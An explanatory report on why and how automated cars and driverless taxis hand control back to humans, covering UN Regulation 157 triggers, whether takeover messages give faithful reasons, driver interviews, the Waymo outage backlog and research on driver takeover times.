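# Explaining why an autonomous system hands control back to a human

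## What happens when a machine hands control to a person

An automated car or aircraft can control itself only under the conditions its engineers prepared it for. When those conditions end, many systems transfer control to a human, who may have been doing something else a moment earlier. The handover is this transfer, from the system's decision to give up control to the moment when the human is in stable control. It begins with a takeover request, a signal for the human to resume control. SAE International's *Automated driving*, an early summary of the car industry's standard terms, uses the term "request to intervene" for this signal. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets approval rules for cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's help, uses "transition demand".

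The person who takes over may be a driver, a pilot or an operator in a remote-control centre, all examples given in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other firms. A driver sits in the moving car, has usually had no training in takeovers and may be reading. Pilots train for the automation dropping out, though they may have many more instruments to interpret. A remote operator cannot feel the vehicle move and has to work out what is happening from what the cameras and data link provide.

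### The levels of automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts road vehicles into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. Level 1 automates either steering or speed and Level 2 automates both, but the human must constantly watch the road and the system. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is active. At Level 3, called conditional automation, the driver does not have to monitor the road, but a licensed driver must always be available to take over, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association. Under the older SAE wording reproduced in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, a Level 4 system copes even if the human does not respond to a request to take over. A Level 5 system works wherever a human could drive.

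Level 3 is the only level at which safety depends on a person who was allowed to stop paying attention, so the handover matters most there. Level 2 designs assume that the driver is already watching when the system disengages, though some drivers are not. A Level 4 car may request help but does not need a response. The line between Levels 3 and 4 is less sharp in practice than on paper, because UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to try to reduce the danger itself if the driver does not respond. A car that could do this safely in every case would meet the definition of Level 4. A Level 3 car is classified as such because its safety plan still includes the driver.

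Few people can buy such a car at present. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold Level 3 systems in Germany, for €6,000 to €7,000. According to S&P Global (2026), a market analyst, these worked only in good weather on approved motorways, at up to 60 km/h until Mercedes raised the limit of its Drive Pilot to 95 km/h. The analyst lists regular deactivation among the reasons they disappointed customers, which makes the handover a commercial problem as well as a safety one. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* (2026) reports that by November 2026 both companies had left Level 3 for the time being. BMW cites weak demand but continues development, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026), and Mercedes told WardsAuto that it is working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph).

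Regulators are still planning for cars that need a human ready to take over. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules keep a separate class for systems that require a "fallback user", and such a system must check that this person is ready before it transfers control.

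### One handover in order

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway late on an autumn afternoon, with a Level 3 system active. This is slightly faster than the 95 km/h that Drive Pilot reached, but UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems up to 130 km/h. The driver is watching a film. The road bends west, and the car runs into fog with a low sun straight ahead.

Until the fog, the system steers, brakes and accelerates, and the driver can override it at any time. While it drives, it also runs a "self-check", the regulation's term for continuously looking for failures and monitoring the detection range, which is the distance at which the sensors can reliably recognise a target.

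Then the system reaches a limit of its operational design domain, the set of conditions (road type, speed, weather and so on) in which its engineers designed it to work. The regulation calls an exit from this domain a planned event if it is predictable when the driver switches the system on, such as the end of the motorway. It classes bad weather, such as fog, as an unplanned event, along with roadworks, missing lane markings, approaching emergency vehicles and loads that fall off lorries.

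Fog can limit the system by cutting its detection range below the car's stopping distance. At 100 km/h the car covers about 28 metres a second. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the rate the regulation uses to identify an imminent collision, it needs about 77 metres to stop, before any delay in reacting. If fog cuts the detection range to 70 metres, the car would have to brake harder than that to stop for a stationary vehicle. Slowing down helps, and the regulation ties the system's maximum speed to the current state of the sensors and the environment. But a lower speed does not restore lane markings that the cameras have lost, so at some point the system has to ask the driver to take over.

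So the car issues the takeover request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites experiments that signalled the request with a sound, a visual message, a vibration or a combination of these. In the example, a chime sounds and the display reads "Fog ahead. Take over." The film stops because the regulation requires the car's own screens to suspend any other activity as soon as the request goes out.

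After requesting a takeover, the car keeps driving, perhaps more slowly, throughout the time budget, the period between the request and the point where the system can no longer drive. If a lorry appears out of the fog during this period and a collision is imminent, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre by itself, since a takeover request is of no use when a crash is one second away.

The driver usually responds, and takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. Researchers generally count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10% of its travel. Other studies end the measurement earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button. Liang and colleagues reject that measure, since the time people take to get physically ready hardly varies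 between situations, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. A driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not know what is in the next lane. The handover continues after the first deliberate input, until the driver has stable control.

If nobody takes over, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, usually slowing to a stop. A severe failure of the system or the vehicle can start the same manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. The manoeuvre can still be risky, because the regulation's definitions count the hard shoulder, the slowest lane and even the car's current lane as possible stopping places. A car that stops in a live lane in fog avoids one danger but becomes an obstacle to the traffic behind it, so there is good reason for the system to try to get the driver to respond.

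### The trigger and the stated reason

The display in the example gave "Fog ahead" as the reason for the handover, but fog may not have caused it. The trigger is the condition inside the system that set off the handover. The stated reason is the explanation the system gives the human.

Suppose low sun flooded the car's forward camera, the software lost the lane markings on both sides, and this triggered a rule that requests a takeover. The other sensors were working adequately in the fog. The message "Fog ahead" would then describe the weather correctly but give the wrong reason for the request. A stated reason is faithful when it matches what actually produced the decision, and plausible when a person finds it convincing. This message is highly plausible but not faithful, because the driver looks up, sees fog and has no cause for doubt. A rough test is to imagine the same stretch of road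 with the sun but no fog. If the car would still have requested a takeover, fog was not the reason.

A message can also be faithful but seem wrong to the driver. If damp air had misted the glass in front of the camera, the faithful message would be "Front camera obscured", but a driver who can see both fog and glare through a clean windscreen might well take that for a fault in the display. A handover can also have more than one cause. Fog scatters sunlight, and it may be that neither the fog nor the sun would have blinded the camera alone, in which case "Fog ahead" is only half of the reason. Faithfulness is therefore partly a matter of degree, and a short message will nearly always leave something out.

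If engineers wrote the trigger as a rule, they can at least find the condition in the code, and a log can show which rule triggered the handover. If the display still reads "Fog ahead", someone chose that wording or made a mistake, and can correct it.

A learned policy is a controller, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training, for instance on many hours of recorded driving, rather than from written rules, so there is no rule about low sun to look up. Training can also make a policy depend on features that nobody intended. Delseny and colleagues cite a well-known image classifier that used the snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. A driving policy could likewise depend on some incidental feature of foggy scenes, and its engineers might not know.

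Even a learned system can have a handover trigger that is simple to describe. Many learned systems compute an uncertainty score, a measure of how unsure the system is of its perception or its next action, and engineers can have the handover start when the score passes a set limit. The score might be high because the scene is unlike anything in the training data, or because the camera image fits two different readings about equally well. But the score doesn't show whether fog or sun, for example, raised it. A further step has to produce an explanation in words, and a sentence about fog would convince the driver whether or not fog had affected the score.

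Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2021 that industry had so far used no machine learning in systems that drive themselves and can transfer control to a human. That is changing. Tesla has moved its driver-supervised system to end-to-end driving, in which a trained network handles everything from sensor input to driving action. S&P Global expects the spread of such designs to make the next Level 3 programmes more viable than the first.

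### What an explanation is for

Whether an unfaithful reason does harm depends on what the person needs it for. The most urgent need is to act correctly in the next few seconds. Delseny and colleagues hold that an operator who takes over must quickly grasp the situation, why control is changing hands, what problem the system failed to solve, and which actions are available. They do not think the operator needs the model's internal logic, and warn that supplying it may be counterproductive when the operator must react fast. By this standard, "Fog ahead" is a fairly good reason. It prompts the driver to look at the road and suggests slowing down, which is right whatever the trigger was. "Lane markings lost" might be better, since it identifies the part of the task that now needs attention.

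Drivers also use explanations to learn when to trust the system later, and the same message misleads them. Someone who reads "Fog ahead" will conclude that the car has trouble with fog. On the next clear evening, driving west into the same low sun, they will switch the system on, start a film and have no reason to expect a request to take over. To teach drivers when to trust the system, an explanation has to be faithful, at least about the kind of situation the system can't handle. The car could give this explanation after the journey, when the driver has time to read two sentences.

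The remaining use of an explanation is to find out afterwards what went wrong. Its readers are engineers, accident investigators and perhaps a court, because the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is active, and the time of the handover may decide who is liable for a crash. UN Regulation No. 157 provides for a data storage system from which investigators can determine how the car and the driver interacted. A record of when the system issued the request and when the driver responded does not by itself explain why the system issued it. Delseny and colleagues want an analysis after a catastrophic failure to identify both the root cause and the scope of the failure, meaning the other circumstances in which it would recur. They consider the scope hard to establish for a learned system, because it results from training and no engineer specified it. If engineers believed the message about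 fog, they would retrain the network on more pictures of fog, and the camera would still fail in low sun. They need a detailed log of pixel brightness, lane estimates and scores, which would be useless to a driver covering 28 metres every second.

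## How rule-based driving systems decide to hand over

Engineers write a trigger by choosing something for the car to measure and setting a limit for it. The car might measure the distance left to a motorway exit, the range of its sensors or the time since the driver last moved. When the value crosses the limit, the car issues a takeover request. For lane-keeping systems, United Nations Regulation No. 157 sets some of these limits and leaves the rest to the manufacturer. To get a system approved under the regulation, the manufacturer has to declare every type of situation in which the car will issue a request, so a list of possible reasons exists before anyone drives the car.

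### Limits the car knows in advance

A motorway exit is the easiest limit to handle because the car's route and position are known. The software compares the distance left to the exit with the distance the car needs. Under the regulation, the request must come early enough for the minimal-risk manoeuvre to stop the car before the exit if the driver never responds.

Two other rules make it possible to calculate this distance. The manoeuvre may begin no earlier than 10 seconds after the request starts, and the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. A car that holds its speed v for a waiting time t and then brakes at a steady rate a covers a distance of

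d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 100 km/h the car travels 278 metres while it waits and 96 metres while it brakes, so it has to start the request at least 374 metres before the exit. At 130 km/h the distance is about 524 metres. The distance is shorter if the car slows down while it waits, and longer if it brakes more gently.

A faithful message is simple to write when the software decides to hand over by comparing a quantity with a limit. The message can give the driver that quantity, as in "Motorway ends in 500 metres."

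### Limits the car meets on the road

The car has no advance notice of fog, roadworks or missing lane markings, so the regulation requires the system to ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects them. The regulation gives precise figures for only one of the quantities involved, the forward detection range. A car approved for speeds up to 60 km/h must be able to detect a target at least 46 metres ahead. The minimum is 90 metres for 100 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h.

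In the earlier example, fog cut the detection range to 70 metres, so the car would have to lower its maximum speed to match. The regulation sets a range of 60 metres for 80 km/h and 75 metres for 90 km/h, so the new maximum would be about 87 km/h. The car could slow down by about 13 km/h and carry on without the driver. If the fog thickened, it could slow down again, but at some point driving so slowly on a motorway would itself become dangerous. The manufacturer decides where that point is and has to defend the choice to the approval authority.

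The regulation doesn't specify how faded a lane marking must be before the car treats it as missing. Engineers might set a minimum confidence for detecting both lines, and have the car ask the driver to take over if detection stays below that level for a set number of seconds. A short limit would trigger requests whenever shadows briefly obscured the markings, while a long one would let the car drive further without detecting its lane reliably.

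The system may also detect a problem too late to give the driver enough warning. Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h when it detects the first cones of a roadworks site 90 metres ahead. It will reach them in just over three seconds, but must give the driver at least ten before it starts the minimal-risk manoeuvre. In the meantime it has to deal with the roadworks itself, though the regulation allows it to stop if something blocks its path. Engineers therefore have to set the limits with some margin, so that the system can still drive for a while after it requests a takeover.

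The regulation also lists conditions that must hold before the driver can switch the system on. For example, the road must have a physical barrier between opposing traffic and must exclude pedestrians and cyclists. If a condition stops holding, the car normally has to request a takeover immediately. One condition is a working data recorder. If the recorder fails on a clear, dry road, the car may ask the driver to take over, and an accurate explanation would probably puzzle most drivers.

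### Faults

The car must also request a takeover as soon as it detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation's requirements. The failure may be a dead sensor or the loss of data the software needs to calculate the car's path. A sensor can also perform badly while still sending data, so the self-check also tests performance. For example, after the car starts, the system must have detected at least one object at or beyond the range the manufacturer declared.

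If a severe fault occurs, such as a failure of the main control unit or brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may start the minimal-risk manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting ten seconds. The manufacturer has to declare which faults have this effect. A single failed sensor counts as severe only if something else also makes the system unsafe.

### A driver who no longer seems available

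The driver of a Level 3 car may watch a film but has to stay available, so the car monitors the driver as well as the road. The car must request a takeover if the driver is out of the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt.

Sleep is harder to detect. The car has to monitor at least two signs of whether the driver is available, such as blinking, eye closure, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. If fewer than two of these have shown within the past 30 seconds that the driver is available, the car gives a distinctive warning. If the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it must issue the takeover request. If a driver falls asleep just after moving their head, these limits allow 30 seconds to pass before the warning, another 15 before the request and another 10 before the car may begin its manoeuvre. The total is 55 seconds, or about 1.5 kilometres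 at 100 km/h. The regulation lets the system judge the driver unavailable at any time, so a manufacturer can make it react sooner.

These signs show that the driver is awake but not that they are aware of the traffic, since someone absorbed in a film still blinks and shifts in the seat.

Drivers can also set off a takeover request by accident. If they press the brake or accelerator beyond a set threshold, or switch on the indicator, the car has to ask them to take over. An accurate explanation of such a request would name the driver's action, for example "You touched the indicator".

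### What the driver must be told

When the request starts, the car must show a visual signal and add a sound, a vibration or both. Within four seconds it must strengthen the warning and, unless it is standing still, include a vibration. The car may begin the minimal-risk manoeuvre after ten seconds, which is a legal minimum, not a measurement of how long drivers need. During the manoeuvre it switches on its hazard lights and heads for the stopping place it can reach with the least risk. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and under the 2023 text the driver can't use it again until they restart the car. A later supplement, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), revised the wording about restarts and restricted some lane changes.

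The regulation distinguishes being attentive from being available. If the driver responds to the request only by taking hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that they are attentive before handing over control. It can check whether they are looking at the road or the mirrors, or whether their head movements are directed towards driving. A driver who is looking at a phone therefore can't end the request just by holding the wheel.

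Under Regulation No. 157, a car that asks the driver to take over must show a picture of hands and a steering wheel, but it does not have to give a reason. The manufacturer may add explanatory text or warning symbols. The closest the regulation comes to requiring a reason is a separate rule that the car must show a visual signal for any failure that affects its ability to meet the regulation's requirements. The driver may therefore learn that something has failed, but the car does not have to identify the fault or link it to the request.

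The car does have to record a reason for investigators. Its data recorder must assign each request to one of eight causes:

- a planned event
- an unplanned event
- an unavailable driver
- an absent or unbuckled driver
- a system failure
- braking by the driver
- acceleration by the driver
- use of the indicator

This is enough to distinguish a sleeping driver from a broken sensor, but it would not show whether fog or low sun caused the request in the earlier example, because the recorder could class both as an "unplanned event". Timestamps need to be accurate only to within one second. A manufacturer that wants to know which lane line disappeared, and why, has to keep a more detailed log of its own.

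### The newer rules

The global rules that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 are UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do.

*Automated Driving Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) records Japan's representative telling the forum that the new rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring of cars in use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. This approach probably gives manufacturers more freedom over how their cars hand over control, but it makes it harder for outsiders to know what a particular car will do.

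In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments to make the rules on takeovers firmer, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The car would have to use more than one type of signal, strengthen its warnings if the person did not respond, and suspend activities such as films when the takeover procedure started. If the person was not suitably engaged when the time ran out, the car would have to bring itself to a safe state. Regulation No. 157 already contains similar requirements, which suggests that the new text is weaker or less clear on these points.

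One proposal would require a car that called off a transfer of control to promptly tell the person that it had done so and why. The summaries contain no matching duty to explain why the car requested a transfer in the first place. Any amendment may take time. Seven parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, have asked for a mandate to revise the rules, with the last drafts due by January 2029, according to Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

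China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. It covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automatic parking. TechNode lists human-machine interaction, user notices and remote assistance among the standard's subjects, but does not mention any duty to explain a takeover request.

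China's representative told the UN working party that the country's national rules built on the draft global regulation and added more detailed provisions. The voluntary standard that GB 44721-2026 replaces already used very similar categories. Code of China's translation of that standard, *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), describes a planned takeover event as one the system knows about in advance, such as reaching the edge of its operational design domain. Its examples of severe failures include a failed computer, a loss of power and a sudden drop in tyre pressure.

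### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Mercedes-Benz and BMW have left Level 3 for now, but China has granted conditional access approval to two Level 3 products (Cheng, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*). The approval came ahead of the mandatory standard, which has yet to take effect.

### What Tesla drivers reported

Few Level 3 cars are on the road, so some of the most detailed accounts of systems giving up control come from drivers of Level 2 cars. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) reports interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot or FSD Beta, a test version that also worked away from motorways. They were asked whether the systems ever disengaged, and in which situations. Tesla has changed its software a great deal since then, so their answers are best read as a record of how earlier versions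 behaved.

Many of the drivers described triggers like those in Regulation No. 157. Autopilot switched itself off when snow covered the cameras or slush covered the radar. For one driver, it switched off at a slip road where the lane line disappeared. It also switched off when drivers ignored its reminders to show that they were paying attention, or when they drove too fast. The drivers remembered different maximum speeds for Autopilot, including 80, 82 and 90 miles per hour, possibly because Tesla had changed the limit between software versions. Some drivers then couldn't switch the system back on until they had parked.

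The system also handed control back to other drivers who were supervising it. One had a hand resting on the wheel when the car reported that no hand was there. The car was estimating attention from the force on the steering wheel, and a resting hand may apply too little force to register. The message reflected the engineers' interpretation of the measurement, which was wrong in this case. "No steering force detected" would have described the measurement more accurately and made clear what the driver should do. In another case, sunglasses seem to have prevented the camera from confirming where the driver was looking.

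Some drivers could not identify any cause. One was on "not a regular road" when the car beeped and prompted them to take control. They drove for 30 seconds, switched the system back on by the next corner and had no further trouble. Another, who worked nights, reported seeing the red steering wheel and an instruction to take over while driving on an empty motorway. A third received a message that the system had aborted because of a "system error", which ruled out the weather and the driver's own behaviour as causes.

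Nordhoff and De Winter call these "random disengagements", but they were random only in the sense that the drivers didn't know what in the software had caused them. The driver who took over for 30 seconds handled the immediate problem well but learned nothing about when it might happen again.

The interviews cannot show how common such cases were, because the researchers recruited through online forums and Tesla groups. Of the respondents, 91% were men and nearly a third worked as engineers. If such interested users could not tell why the system had stopped, ordinary drivers would probably have done no better. The study also relied on the drivers' accounts without checking them against the cars' logs. The driver who blamed slush on the radar may have been right, but the slush was a visible and plausible cause, so it would have been easy to blame even if the fault lay elsewhere.

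### When a driverless taxi asks for help

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so any request has to go to a person elsewhere, who does not always take control. In October 2026 the United Kingdom proposed terms to the UN working group (also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs) that separate remote assistance, where a person gives the car information while it continues to drive itself, from remote driving, where the person drives. Only remote driving involves a handover in the full sense.

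Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published after a power cut on 20 December 2025, describes one kind of request made by its driverless taxis in San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. They can usually do this alone, but occasionally they request a "confirmation check" to make sure they are making the safest choice, which sounds like remote assistance. Waymo does not explain what makes a car request a check at one dark junction and not at the next, so the trigger could be a written rule, an uncertainty score or some combination of the two.

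The power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the number of requests rose sharply. The backlog made some cars wait for an answer, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo later paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait long. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last one will not get an answer for another five minutes. Each car may be blocking a junction while it waits. The same staffing could be generous on an ordinary day, when cars run into trouble at different times and for unrelated reasons,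 but a power cut affects them all at once. Fog can also affect a group of Level 3 cars at once, but each of those can ask its own driver.

Waymo attributes the delays to this spike in requests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out mobile phone networks, and warns of the risk if robotaxis lose contact with their remote staff. Waymo's account does not mention the networks. Both problems could have occurred together, but they need different remedies, because extra staff can't help a car without a connection.

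Some of the stranded taxis were also blocking one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff might then need to free the cars in a particular order. This is difficult if the assistance system treats every car as a separate case. A staff member who receives a request about a dark traffic light may know exactly why that car stopped, but not that another taxi has to move first.

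Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts. It is now giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but the cars will also make more of these decisions without a human check.

The European Commission has proposed that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The United Kingdom has suggested possible new requirements for what a vehicle should do when the remote support it expects does not arrive. If the driver of a Level 3 car does not respond to a takeover request, Regulation No. 157 already requires the car to wait at least ten seconds and then come to a stop. That would not help a taxi already stopped in the middle of a junction.

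## How much time drivers need

A car approved under Regulation No. 157 must give the driver at least ten seconds before it starts the minimal-risk manoeuvre. Whether ten seconds is enough depends on what the driver must have done by then. Researchers have timed several steps of the handover and sometimes used the same name for different steps, so readers can interpret a figure only if they know which step it measures.

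### From hands on the wheel to full awareness

According to *Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019), drivers who take over have to look back at the road, assess the traffic, decide what to do, move their hands and feet to the controls, and then steer or brake. Some studies time how soon drivers look back at the road or put their hands on the wheel, but most of the evidence is about takeover time, which ends with the driver's first deliberate input.

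Drivers take longer to regain stable control than to take over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) analysed 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments with 30 and 28 drivers. The drivers played a puzzle game on a smartphone while the car drove itself through a city, and usually had five seconds' warning before they had to take over. Their steering settled about eight seconds after the takeover, and their speed after eight to ten seconds. Both times are a few seconds longer when measured from the takeover request.

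The analysis covered at most the first 17 seconds after each takeover, so it would have missed any slower improvement. Gruden and colleagues summarise other experiments that found slower recoveries. Kim and colleagues told drivers to say "stable" once they felt fully able to drive, and drivers took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments. In another experiment, about a quarter of the drivers spent more than 10 seconds of each minute outside their lane, and this went on for over five minutes. Stable control therefore takes about ten seconds, half a minute or several minutes, depending on the measure.

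A driver has full situation awareness when they have noticed what matters around the car, understand it and can anticipate what will happen next. Researchers can't directly observe the moment a driver regains it. Tan and Zhang found that awareness was best when the request to take over came 16 to 30 seconds before the system reached its limit. They compared lengths of warning and didn't time the return of awareness, but their result suggests that ten seconds is short for regaining full awareness.

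### How soon drivers first steer or brake

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers in one set of conditions. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Only five of the studies used a real car. The researchers also counted a button press as a takeover and included some Level 2 experiments, so the mean combines slightly different responses and levels of automation.

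Much of the range comes from differences between the experiments. In one, drivers had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, drivers saw a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds. These drivers had no reason to hurry, and were probably just as able as those in the first experiment. In experiments that compared a short time budget with a long one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over.

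Takeover time depends on what drivers choose to do as well as what they can do. Drivers react sooner when they have less time, but they may react badly. In 2013 Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared time budgets of five and seven seconds at 120 km/h. Average takeover times were 2.10 and 2.89 seconds respectively, according to a review of 100 articles by Liang and colleagues. Drivers given the two extra seconds used about 0.8 of them before acting, which left about 1.2 for the manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues list this experiment among those in which short budgets or a high mental workload led to fast but hazardous braking or steering. Seven seconds has since become a common budget in experiments, although Gold's drivers still had low situation awareness with it.

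Most experiments test urgent requests. Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) deals with requests that leave plenty of time, such as those before a planned motorway exit. They observed 26 drivers, aged 20 to 52, in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without another task. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. In the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers advise designers to consider the whole range of times, not just the average.

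### What makes drivers slower

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. The table gives the average differences in takeover time. An asterisk marks averages from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request, compared with being alert and having no other task* | +1.19 s |
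| Other traffic, compared with none* | +0.49 s |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Taking over for the second time, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| A request with sound or vibration, compared with a purely visual one* | −1.41 s |

By these figures, the driver who was watching a film when the car ran into fog would take about 0.3 seconds longer to take over if the film was on the car's own screen. If it was on a phone in their hand, the delay would be more than a second, because they would have to put the phone down and reach for the controls. The exact delay is uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for other differences between the studies, a handheld device added only about 0.6 seconds. They still recommend against allowing handheld tasks in cars where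 a takeover could be urgent.

Drivers take longer to take over in heavier traffic because they have more to check before they act. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), which Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any level of traffic.

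Studies disagree about whether older drivers need more time. Older drivers in the Körber experiment were about as fast as young ones, and in heavy traffic their average was 3.41 seconds. Li and colleagues (2018) had drivers read before a less urgent request and found averages of 4.33 seconds for older drivers and 3.61 for younger ones. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even though some experiments compared groups with average ages of about 20 and 70. Older people do react more slowly in simple tests, but the researchers suggest that they may compensate by driving more cautiously or by getting less absorbed in other tasks. Perhaps older drivers hurry only when a crash is close, which would fit both the Körber and Li results. Few studies include drivers over 80.

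There is less evidence on drowsiness, partly because many studies did not record how drowsy their drivers were. Tiredness can make a takeover worse without delaying it. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues in which drivers had five seconds to take over. Tired drivers braked harder, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing than alert drivers. A driver who is asleep may not respond at all.

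Researchers disagree about how much tasks other than driving matter. Gold, Happee and Bengler, in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018), built statistical models from 753 simulated takeovers and tested them on 729 more. The time budget, the traffic and the number of earlier takeovers strongly influenced how drivers performed, while age and other tasks explained little. But the experiments all used the same emergency, two crashed vehicles blocking the lane, so a handheld task might matter more in more varied situations.

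### Why averages mislead

A time budget has to suit slow drivers as well as typical ones. Most drivers take over within a few seconds, but a few take far longer. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this kind of long tail. Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution fitted their 520 average takeover times better than a bell curve did.

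Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the takeover times of individual drivers are log-normal with a mean m of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation s of 1.5 seconds. The mean is close to the one Zhang and colleagues found. Their own standard deviation, 1.45 seconds, describes the spread between group averages and not between drivers. However, the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate report standard deviations between drivers of 0.8 to 1.84 seconds, so 1.5 is plausible. The two parameters of the distribution are

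σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) ≈ 0.269

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2 ≈ 0.859

and the share of drivers who have not yet acted when a time budget B runs out is

1 − Φ((ln B − μ)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The results for three budgets are:

| Time budget | Drivers who are late | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 7.4% | 139 m |
| 7 s | 1.8% | 194 m |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 278 m |

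Half of these drivers act within 2.4 seconds, so five seconds might seem generous to a designer who looked only at typical drivers. When drivers have ten seconds, about one in 370 is late. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, fewer than one in a million would be. Drivers would need 11.7 seconds for the rate to fall to one in 1,000, and 16.2 seconds for one in 10,000.

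The share of late drivers also rises quickly when something slows everyone down. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer mean takeover time usually had a wider spread too. If a handheld phone raised the mean in the example from 2.7 to 4.0 seconds and widened the spread in proportion, about 9% of drivers would exceed a seven-second budget, up from 1.8%.

The published averages may also be too short. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same drivers took part in more than one condition, and people are about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. A driver on a real motorway may not have had a takeover request for months. Some averages also exclude drivers who never reacted, the ones a designer most needs to know about. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate how likely a crash is or set a general safe time budget. The same caution applies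 to the far end of the log-normal curve, since hardly any experiment is large enough to check it.

### Evidence from real roads

People may behave differently in a simulator, where a crash can't hurt them. Favarò and colleagues collected data on 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the simulator studies. But these vehicles were semi-autonomous and their drivers were probably already watching the road, so the times may not apply to someone watching a film.

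Real cars may also give far less warning than experimenters do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two cars drifted out of their lane after reaching their systems' limits. One issued its takeover request about 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other about 0.47 seconds before. In the log-normal example, only about three drivers in 1,000 would have acted within 0.56 seconds. A driver already watching the road might have noticed the drift before the warning, but one who relied on the request would almost certainly have been too late.

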